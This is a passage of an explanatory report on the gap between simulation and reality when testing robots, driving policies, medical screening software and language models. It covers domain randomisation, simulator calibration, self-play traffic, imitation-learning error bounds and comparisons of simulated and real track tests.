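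In the simple version, the policy chose a speed and direction once a second, and the simulator moved the robot directly to the resulting position. The detailed version passed the same commands to a leg controller, and the simulator calculated the forces and ground contacts 240 times a second. The team trained three networks for each combination of robot, simulator and level of detail, then tested them in 1,100 simulated episodes.

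Policies trained with simple physics usually did better, even in tests with detailed physics. For the A1 trained in iGibson, the success rates were 62.1% with simple training and 24.2% with detailed training. But the team ran this test with a leg controller that the detailed-physics policies had never used. When it later repeated the test with the controller used in their training, simple training lost its advantage for the A1 trained in iGibson. It still did better in the other combinations, for instance by 68.9% to 45.4% for the AlienGo trained in Habitat.

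The detailed-physics policies transferred badly between simulators, which is more direct evidence of overfitting. An A1 policy trained with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 49.8% of episodes in Habitat but 22.3% in iGibson. Both simulators use the same physics engine, so the policy must have depended on smaller differences in their setup.

The advantage of simple physics may instead come from its speed, which allows more training in less time. In one comparison, the simple version completed 500 million training steps in three days, while the detailed version completed 50 million in seven. When tested under detailed physics, the policy trained on simple physics had a success rate 12 percentage points higher. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the scale of its training. Separating the effect of extra training from that of simpler physics would require a comparison with equal numbers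 of steps. The team trained both versions until they seemed to stop improving, which weakens the case that lack of experience explains the whole gap. But a policy that seems to have levelled off after 50 million steps might improve again by 500 million.

The team also tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby. They ran three networks of each kind on the same five routes, making 15 runs per kind, and repeated the routes in a simulated copy of the lobby.

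| Training | Success in the simulated lobby | Success in the real lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed physics, iGibson | 20% | about 67% |
| Simple physics, Habitat | 93% | 100% |

A caption in the paper gives 20–60% for the detailed-physics policies, but this matches their simulated results. The real robot's range was 40–67%.

A policy that has overfitted its simulator should do worse in reality than in simulation. The detailed-physics policies trained in Habitat did worse, but those trained in iGibson did much better on the real robot than in simulation. Truong and colleagues observed that the detailed-physics policies gave slow, cautious commands and often got stuck near furniture, and attributed this to too little experience. The detailed-physics policies trained in Habitat came within 20 cm of an obstacle about 41 times per run, compared with 3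 times for the simple-physics policies.

Fifteen runs are also a small sample. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, by the calculation for zero failures in the previous section, and the repeated routes weaken the evidence further. There is stronger evidence that simple training did better than iGibson's detailed training, since simple training produced no failures and detailed training produced about five. If both were equally good and the runs were independent, the chance that all five failures would come from detailed training would be about 2%.

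The real Spot uses a controller from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, that is not public, so the detailed simulation had to model a different one. Leaving the legs out worked better than modelling the wrong controller, at least for a robot that already walked well. Truong and colleagues accept that simple physics would not be enough for learning to walk or to handle objects, where the forces are part of the task. The experiment therefore supports Dobbe and colleagues' warning about irrelevant or wrong detail, but gives no reason to prefer crude simulators in general.

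### Domain randomisation and its cost

The CARLA road test used domain randomisation for weather and camera images, but developers can also apply it to physical settings such as friction. They choose a range for each uncertain setting, draw new values from those ranges for each practice run, and train the policy to score well on average across the runs. A trick that works at only one value of friction then adds little to the average score.

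Muratore and colleagues tested this on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator, using the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation usually succeeded on the real machines, without any practice on them. The test shows that randomisation helped, but not how much of the failure came from optimisation bias and how much from errors in the simulator's settings, which could also ruin a policy that nobody had optimised.

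The team also used the bias to decide when to stop training. Its procedure trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators and several rivals on fresh sets, then measures how far each rival beats the candidate on the rival's own simulators. If the average lead might still exceed a chosen limit, it starts again with more simulators. This gives an approximate guarantee for other simulators from the same ranges. All the policies did worse with the real pole than with the ball. The researchers suspected wear in a plastic gear. Their simulator did not represent this wear, so no choice of ranges would have covered it.

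Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved that a policy can transfer without any real data. They compare its total reward over H steps in the real world with that of the best possible policy. Under their conditions, the difference grows more slowly than H, roughly in proportion to √H or less, so the average loss per step approaches zero in a long task. The proof needs three main conditions:

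- One of the simulators must match reality.
- The policy must have a memory, so that it can work out from recent events which simulator it seems to be in.
- The machine must be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time.

A robot arm usually meets the last condition because it can move back after a mistake, but a car that hits someone cannot undo the collision. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Their theorem explains why randomisation works well for many laboratory robots, but its guarantee does not cover tasks where a mistake can be irreversible.

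Memory also affects how cautious a policy has to be. Ignoring reaction time, a car can stop within distance d from a speed of

v = √(2μgd)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With 40 m of clear road, the limit is about 90 km/h on a dry surface with μ = 0.8, but only 45 km/h on a slippery one with μ = 0.2. If developers train a policy across this whole range and require it to stop in time every time, it must drive at 45 km/h on dry roads too, unless it can detect the friction. A policy with memory could brake gently, notice how the car responds and then speed up.

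Muratore and colleagues found a similar drawback in simulation. An existing method they tested, which concentrates on the hardest of the randomised simulators, did better in difficult conditions such as low friction but somewhat worse at the normal settings. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, who work on humanoid robots, say in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) that developers have moved away from heavy randomisation because it makes policies too conservative. They cite earlier work for this and offer no measurements of their own. Some extra caution may be welcome in a driverless car, but braking without reason can cause an accident.

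Developers have to choose the randomisation ranges before training. If the ranges are too narrow, real conditions may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may learn to be slow. Randomisation also covers only the factors developers thought to vary. The models that failed at altered roadworks might have coped if developers had realised that the arrangement of signs and cones mattered and had varied it in training.

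### Calibration on real measurements

Measurements from the real machine can narrow the ranges. After the first trials with Spot, Truong and colleagues commanded the robot to move at random speeds and recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual motion. They then added errors of the same size to the simple simulator. The new policies still reached the goal every time, and their path efficiency, which rewards short routes, rose from about 83% to 88–89%. Jakobi and colleagues used measured noise in much the same way in 1995.

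*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice of randomisation ranges. The method trains a policy on randomised simulators, runs it on the real robot and records its score. A statistical model then predicts which ranges would produce a better real score, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the method on a pendulum that had to swing itself upright and a robot arm that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. For each method in the comparison, they trained 20 policies and ran each five times.

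Policies trained on data-sheet values solved the pendulum task in simulation but failed on the real pendulum. The calibrated ranges centred on masses and lengths that differed from the data sheet by only 2–5%. The researchers believe that these small differences together changed the motion enough to explain the failure. However, their method searches for settings that produce good policies, whether or not the settings are correct, so the adjusted masses may partly have compensated for something else the simulator lacked.

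Fixed randomisation also solved the pendulum task in the median case, so the main advantage of calibration was that results varied less between policies. An older method, which adjusts the simulator until its movements match recordings from the robot, sometimes settled on extreme values. The next policy was then useless, so its recordings were uninformative and made the following calibration worse. With the newer method, a poor real score alone did not show whether training had failed or the policy had failed to transfer.

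Calibration has limits. A setting that compensates for a missing mechanism may work for the movements in the recordings but fail for others. A calibrated model also goes out of date as parts wear. The optimisation bias can also return, because developers who pick the policy with the best result from several noisy real trials will overestimate how good it is unless they test it again.

Calibration also takes a lot of work, and the results for one simulator may not apply to another. Morgenstein and colleagues argue that this ties a company to whichever simulator it has calibrated, even if that simulator is bad for learning. For the humanoid robot Apollo, they used two simulators. A first policy learned to walk in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or limits on motor force. A second policy learned to reproduce the same postures in a carefully calibrated simulator, and they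 then transferred this policy to the real robot. They report that the transfer worked but give no success rates. The first simulator doesn't have to model forces accurately, because the second policy copies only the postures.

### Simulators built from recordings

Developers can reconstruct a street scene from recordings instead of writing it by hand. This addresses one cause of the roadworks failures, since real roadworks do not all follow the template used by a simulator's designers. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that rebuilds real junctions inside CARLA and fills them with traffic recorded by sensors at those junctions. The streets and movements are based on real ones, but CARLA still generates the camera images.

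Aghajanzadeh and colleagues discuss two other methods that produce the pictures from recordings. NAVSIM shows a model one recorded scene, then follows the model's planned path for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Because the model plans only once, it never has to deal with the results of its own errors. HUGSIM reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, so it can draw the view from places where the recording car never was. The test car can therefore leave the recorded route, but the benchmark still scores the path the model planned, which may differ from the path the car drove.

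Reconstruction is most reliable near the recorded route. Farther away, the software must estimate surfaces that the camera never saw, and the picture may become blurred or distorted. A policy could learn to use the blur as a sign that it has drifted out of its lane, but a real street has no such blur. Replayed traffic also doesn't react to the test car, so if the test car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it.

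A learned world model replaces most of the hand-written simulator with a neural network. The network receives recent camera pictures and the car's next action, and generates the pictures that should follow. It then repeats the step, starting from its own output. XPeng's generative simulator works this way, as does one of the two simulators comma.ai used to train its policies. Developers do not have to specify friction, lighting or the shape of a traffic cone, because the network learns how they look and behave from recordings.

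The errors in such a model are harder to identify than a wrong friction value. They can build up over time, since each generated picture depends on the one before. They are also likely to be largest in situations that were rarely recorded. Ordinary drivers almost never steer at a stopped lorry, so the recordings contain little about what happens next, and the network might generate a picture in which the lorry has moved away. A policy trained in this model could learn to act as if stopped lorries will move out of its way.

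In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a computer game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing, but this did not work in the actual game. Making the model's predictions more random reduced the problem, much as domain randomisation does for friction.

Developers of driving systems can take a similar precaution by training several world models and distrusting a policy where the models disagree. This misses any errors the models share, but a separate test simulator like comma.ai's offers some protection against those.

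### Successful transfers

Despite these problems, many policies trained in simulation work on real machines. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground, robot arms that assemble parts, and drones that beat human champions in races. The CARLA road test and comma.ai's driver-assistance software are examples from driving. These successes contradict Brooks's prediction that such policies would almost certainly fail.

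Successful transfers do not contradict the optimisation bias, because a policy can perform worse than its simulated score and still be very good. If a drone completes 99% of simulated races and 95% of real ones, its developers will probably call the transfer a success. The same drop would be unacceptable in how often a self-driving car avoids hitting pedestrians. A list of successes also cannot show how often transfer works, because it leaves out unpublished failures.

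The successful robots also had an easier task because they dealt mainly with ground, air and solid objects, whose behaviour engineers can measure and then vary in training. People are harder to model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about how they behave.

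## People and systems that react to the machine

A recording of traffic shows how people behaved around the car that made it. If another car takes its place and drives differently, people will respond in ways the recording does not contain. Dobbe and colleagues were thinking of this kind of interaction when they warned about over-specified simulation.

### Replayed traffic

The simplest way to put real traffic into a simulator is log replay, which NAVSIM uses. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does.

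Suppose a person is joining a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h), level with car B in the nearest lane. The person indicates, and B's driver brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds. B falls back by ½ × 2 × 4² = 16 m, and the joining car moves into the space. B then returns to 25 m/s.

A developer now replays this scene with a policy driving the joining car. If the policy never indicates, B brakes anyway, and the policy passes the test by moving into the gap. On a real motorway B's driver would have had no reason to brake, so B would still be alongside and the cars would collide, which the replay does not show.

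Replay can also produce a false collision. Suppose a better policy indicates, moves over and then settles at 20 m/s. The replayed B still returns to 25 m/s, closes a 20 m gap in four seconds and hits the policy's car from behind. A real driver would have eased off the accelerator.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They use "false confidence" for a failure that testing misses and "false alarm" for one that occurs only in testing. False confidence can let a dangerous car onto the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

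Some benchmarks reduce false alarms by counting only the collisions that the tested car caused. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested policies on 10,000 replayed scenes. One policy collided in 2.0% of them but was at fault under the benchmark's rules in only 0.7%. Such rules do nothing about hidden collisions, and they may also leave out collisions in which the tested car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

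### Compounding errors in imitation

Even on an empty road, a driving policy's own mistakes can take it into situations that the recorded data doesn't cover. Policies that learn by imitating an expert are especially prone to this, because a good driver's recordings contain few examples of recovering from a bad position.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let e be the policy's error rate, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encountered. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Compared with the expert, the policy's extra cost is at most

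eT²

Along the expert's route, a policy with an error rate of e per step makes eT mistakes on average over T steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too, so each mistake leads to at most T wrong steps. Multiplying eT by T gives an upper bound of eT² wrong steps on average.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the highest possible cost of the whole task. If each mistake affected only one step, the total would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. A policy reaches the bound if it makes its one mistake at the start of every run and never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers, the expected cost is about 37.

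The comma.ai comparison fits this pattern, since the imitating policy did best on recordings and worst in closed-loop tests.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), trains the policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the right action.
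4. Add the labelled situations to the earlier data, train again and repeat.

The error rate e now refers to situations the policy itself reaches. If one mistake never adds more than u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most ueT. With e = 1%, T = 100 and u = 1, this is 1. The improvement depends on being able to recover, because after a mistake that can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to eT². DAgger therefore helps more with a car that drifts within its lane than with one that has pulled out in front of a lorry. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the policy's own mistakes lead to harder situations.

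Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on laps driven by a person kept falling off, and more laps did not help because most of them were very similar. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. On a real road, DAgger would mean letting a policy that still drives badly make mistakes in traffic, which is a strong reason to use a simulator.

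### Road users that respond

A simulated driver can follow a rule instead of a recording. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the vehicle's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* a safe distance. On an empty road the vehicle accelerates towards v₀. When s falls below s*, the bracket becomes negative and the vehicle brakes.

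This rule would remove the invented collision on the motorway, because B would slow down behind the policy's car. But the standard rule responds only to the vehicle ahead, so B would never brake to let another car in. A policy that indicates and waits for a gap might wait a long time.

In self-play, other road users are copies of the policy under training. They react to it and improve with it, and nobody has to write rules for them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example in driving, Apple's simulator GIGAFLOW. One neural network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world, from pedestrians to lorries. Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses it for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable movements.

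Practising with identical drivers would be poor training, so the developers randomly varied the weights of these rewards. Some drivers are cautious, others often run red lights, and none can observe another's weights. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly at random moments. Red lights last no more than ten seconds, so that drivers who are heavily penalised for running them never gain by doing so. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

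The policy was trained without recordings of human driving, but it beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team examined them all and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. It attributed the others to simulated drivers that swerved into the car or to scenes that began with a collision. The team published videos of the collisions, but an independent review of who was at fault would be stronger evidence.

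In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these tests as driving among recorded human drivers. The vehicles started from recorded positions, and in Waymax they followed recorded paths, but a formula set their speed. The tests therefore do not show how the policy would interact with live drivers.

In a test where every driver was a copy of the policy, cars drove more than 3 million km on average before colliding or leaving the road. The paper compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But for this test the team set all the drivers to prioritise safety, removed random disturbances from their motion and made each vehicle seem 10 cm larger on every side. The result shows that the copies rarely crash into each other, which is a much easier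 task than avoiding unfamiliar drivers.

### Conventions that people do not share

Copies of a policy can converge on a rule that no human follows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used GIGAFLOW's approach to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one into a real car. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one gave way. A line on the side road marked where its driver should yield.

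No cars collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way, which is the opposite of the traffic rule. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the copies of the policy were avoiding each other in a way that had little to do with the lines. A policy that enters from the side road and expects the other car to stop could hit a human driver who knows the rule and keeps going.

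Some of these problems appeared in CARLA, where the other cars were not driven by copies of the policy. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations and judged that in 14% the policy had failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation. Sometimes the policy tried to overtake while another car was coming towards it, and both cars braked and then stayed where they were. On one set of routes, the Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

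Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and their better policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. More training might fix some of the failures, but it would be less likely to fix a convention that already works well among the copies, since changing it would not improve their results.

A small amount of human driving can make such conventions less likely. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a simple policy τ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy π by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions that τ would consider unlikely. In simplified form, π minimises

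self-play loss + λ × D(τ, π)

where D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In replayed scenes, the share of at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% with pure self-play to 0.7%. With 30 hours of human driving it was 0.8%, so more data brought no clear benefit. The policy left the road more often than before, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

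The 30 minutes cover only the driving that τ imitated. The streets, starting positions and destinations in the self-play scenes also came from real recordings. The human drivers in the test were replayed and could not respond to the policy, so the test shows only that the policy fits in better with what people had already done. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a larger model of human driving for the same purpose, on the grounds that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

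*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with DAgger to train models that drive from images. It reports that the models' driving skills transfer to real images after light adaptation of the part that interprets images. This addresses differences in appearance between simulation and reality, but does not show how people would respond to such a car.

### Measuring agreement with human driving

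The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a common test of how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. A policy receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and controls up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds. The test calculates how likely the recorded speeds, accelerations, distances and collisions were among many simulated versions of the scene, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

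| Control of the road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Recorded human behaviour | 0.72 |
| Best model in GIGAFLOW's comparison | 0.66 |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.62 |
| All stand still | 0.50 |
| All continue in a straight line at constant speed | 0.32 |

GIGAFLOW's score is good for a policy trained without human data. But road users that never move score 0.50, mainly because, like most people, they seldom collide or leave the road. GIGAFLOW's score is therefore only about halfway between those of stationary traffic and recorded behaviour. For speed alone it scored 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recordings and at least 0.33 for every model trained on human driving.

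A high score would show that simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. But the recordings contain few unusual cars, so the score could be high even if some simulated drivers respond incorrectly to them.

### How people adapt to driverless cars

Simulated road users come from recordings, rules or copies of the driving policy. None of these contains information about how people will behave once they are used to driverless cars.

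Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to examine how pedestrians might react to driverless cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver risks that the driver is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If people learn that driverless cars always stop, this risk largely disappears, and they may step out more often. The cars would then be slower and less useful, even if nobody was hurt.

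The same change could also increase the number of injuries. The expected number of pedestrians hit per mile is

s × f

where s is the number of people who step out per mile and f is the chance that the car fails to stop for one of them. Suppose f is 1 in 100,000 and somebody steps out every 50 miles. The car then hits a pedestrian about once in 5 million miles. If people come to trust the cars and step out every 10 miles, the figure becomes once in 1 million miles, although the software has not changed. A good simulator may help to estimate f, but s depends on habits that have not formed yet.

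Early experiments cannot show how people will behave once they are used to a machine. In 2015 researchers at Stanford University hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and watched how pedestrians reacted to the apparently empty car. Most crossed in front of it much as usual, but they might act differently after meeting such cars every day for a year.

Some people also adapt with hostile intent. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. A simulator could easily have reproduced this, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

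Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed this case in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The distribution in use, called Q earlier, becomes Q(θ) because it depends on the model θ. Developers can release a model, collect new data, retrain and repeat. If the loss function is well behaved and people's behaviour changes only slightly when the model changes, this process settles on a model that is optimal for the data it produces. If people respond strongly, it may never settle. Even a stable model may not be the best one available, since another might have led people to behave more safely. Each round needs data from real use, so developers cannot complete the process before release.

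### Eye screening in Thai clinics

People also react to medical software. Google developed a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, it caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders caught 74%. Its false-alarm rate was only slightly higher than theirs.

Emma Beede and colleagues then studied the system in use at eleven Thai clinics, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses took and uploaded the photographs, and the system was supposed to return a result within minutes. Before the system was introduced, patients had often waited weeks for a specialist's assessment.

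In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Its designers had set a strict standard to avoid wrong diagnoses. But many clinics took the photographs in ordinary rooms, and only two had a dedicated room that staff could darken. In brighter rooms, patients' pupils stayed smaller and the photographs came out darker or blurred. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they could see the retina well enough.

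A test on gradable images does not measure this loss. If each patient had one image and refusals were unrelated to disease, a system that caught 97% of cases in gradable images would identify 0.79 × 97% ≈ 77% of all cases on the spot. Under the study's rules, patients with ungradable images were referred to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared an unnecessary journey would cause hardship. Slow connections added to the problem, and one clinic that lost its internet for two hours screened about 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

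The early failures came mostly from the arrangements around the model, and the system later worked well. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, covering 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients. The specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8% and cleared 95.5%. In 2024 Google announced that partners in India and Thailand would use the system to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

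### Medical advice from language models

In the Thai clinics, trained nurses worked with the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) examined how the public uses a model without help. Andrew Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave them written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose how urgently to seek care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

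The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
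| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The conversations suggest two reasons. Users often left out important symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but they usually listed others too, and many users did not choose the relevant one.

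The participants were acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worry more. All three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on tests without users would not show that, because these three already scored almost perfectly at naming conditions in such tests.

### Better simulation or a trial in use

A more realistic simulator could have exposed several of the failures above. Simulating traffic that reacts to the vehicle removes false collisions, and a closed-loop test reveals compounding errors without human participants. Google's developers could have darkened and blurred their test images and calculated upload times from the clinics' connection speeds. They would have needed measurements from the clinics, but not a trial with patients, and could have found the lighting problem by visiting with a camera.

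It is less clear that a simulation could have predicted the nurses' response. They discouraged patients because they knew how hard the journey to hospital would be. Interviews beforehand might have revealed this concern, but not how many patients would stay away as a result.

Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases and chose the right level of care in about 57%. This reproduced some of the drop from 94.9%, so testing with them would have given developers a warning. But real users did much worse, and the simulated results poorly predicted how they would do with a particular model. A simulated patient writes clear sentences and reads the whole reply, which a worried person may not do.

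A trial would have found both problems within weeks, but it can miss changes in behaviour when people adapt slowly. Fifty driverless cars may be too few to change how pedestrians in a city cross the road. To find out whether thousands of cars do, developers have to keep measuring how often pedestrians step into the road as the service grows.

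## How well simulated tests predict tests on real vehicles

Developers run their driving software through thousands of simulated tests, each of which ends in a pass or a fail. To find out how often these verdicts give false confidence or raise false alarms, researchers have to run the same tests in simulation and in reality and count four outcomes:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
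| Fails in simulation | a: correct warning | b: false alarm |
| Passes in simulation | c: false confidence | d: correct pass |

The rate of false confidence can mean either the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, c/(c + d), or the share of real failures that the simulation misses, c/(a + c). If 10 of 1,000 tests fail in reality, and a simulator misses five of these and raises no false alarms, the first rate is about 0.5% and the second is 50%.

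### A pedestrian test in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated test results with a real car's behaviour. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. In the LGSVL driving simulator, they built a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The simulated and real cars both used Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program.

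The pedestrian's behaviour varied in three ways: the delay before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The researchers drew 1,294 combinations at random and simulated each one. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so this threshold left only 0.4 m between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead. About 2% of the simulated cases were unsafe.

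The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three were marginally safe (they had passed but were close to unsafe combinations), and two were robustly safe, with only safe combinations around them. The real car was a Lincoln saloon, and a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs.

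| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robustly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the predicted failures were unsafe on the track and that 93.3% of the predicted passes were safe. The second figure is 14 of 15 and combines the marginal cases (9 of 10) with the robust ones (5 of 5). Both figures are percentages of runs, although the paper describes them as percentages of test cases, and the 23 runs are repeats of seven cases.

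Eight runs say little about the true rate p at which predicted failures turn out to be unsafe. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of p at which five or more unsafe runs out of eight would have a chance of only 2.5%:

Σ C(8, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁸⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 5 to 8

This gives p ≈ 24%. The matching calculation for five or fewer unsafe runs gives the upper end, 91%. For the 14 safe runs out of 15, the interval is 68% to 99.8%. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent. Repeats of the same case are not independent evidence about other cases, so the real uncertainty is larger.

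The one instance of false confidence was a marginal case. The car had stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation, but on the track it came within 1.94 m in one of three runs, with an estimated 0.75 seconds to a collision, the shortest time in the experiment. A robustly safe case also came close to failing on the track, where the distance fell to 2.79 m in one run, compared with 5.45 m in simulation.

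A stricter limit in simulation would have been a poor remedy. The team would have had to raise the limit above 5.85 m to fail the case with that distance. Six of the seven cases would then have failed in simulation, and false alarms among the track runs would have risen from 3 to 15.

The counts also depend on which cases the team chose to test on the track. If the track percentages applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, unsafe cases that had failed in simulation would make up about 1.3% of the total (0.02 × 62.5%), and unsafe cases that had passed would make up about 6.5% (0.98 × 6.7%). More than four-fifths of the unsafe cases would then have passed in simulation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because two-thirds of the track runs for passing cases were of marginal passes. But when nearly all cases pass in simulation, even a low rate of wrong passes can account for most of the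 unsafe cases.

### Where the disagreements came from

Some of the differences came from the track equipment. It could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also put the car in a slightly different starting position.

To separate these errors from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, worked out from the recordings how the dummy had moved, and re-simulated each run five times. They measured the worst mismatch between the car's real and simulated paths, counting a metre of displacement as equal to a second of delay. This mismatch averaged between 5 and 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope.

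The five simulations of each run also differed from one another, by between 1 and 4 on the same measure. The simulator always produces the same output from the same input, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. If developers simulate a borderline case only once, it may therefore pass by luck.

Recordings from the track suggested three kinds of fault. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The team diagnosed only the track runs, so they could not rule out that a simulated failure matched a real one but had a different cause. Correcting the fault found in simulation might not then make the real car safe.

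Conditions on a test track can also differ from those on a public road. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements of artificial rain at a German test site. When operators set the equipment to 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour, the average rainfall was about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. A car that passes the 50 mm test there has driven in less than two-thirds of the stated rainfall. The drops may also differ from natural ones in size and speed, which affects how they scatter a laser scanner's light.

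### Similar pictures and matching verdicts

The GoMentum experiment matched simulated and real runs and compared how safe they were. Research on the reality gap often measures something else. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected their 235 studies from 4,195 publications and classified the aims and evidence of each. Of the 235, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and 222 (94%) reported a procedure for validating their method or measuring the gap. Such a procedure may show only that a new simulator is better than an old one, not that its remaining errors are acceptable.

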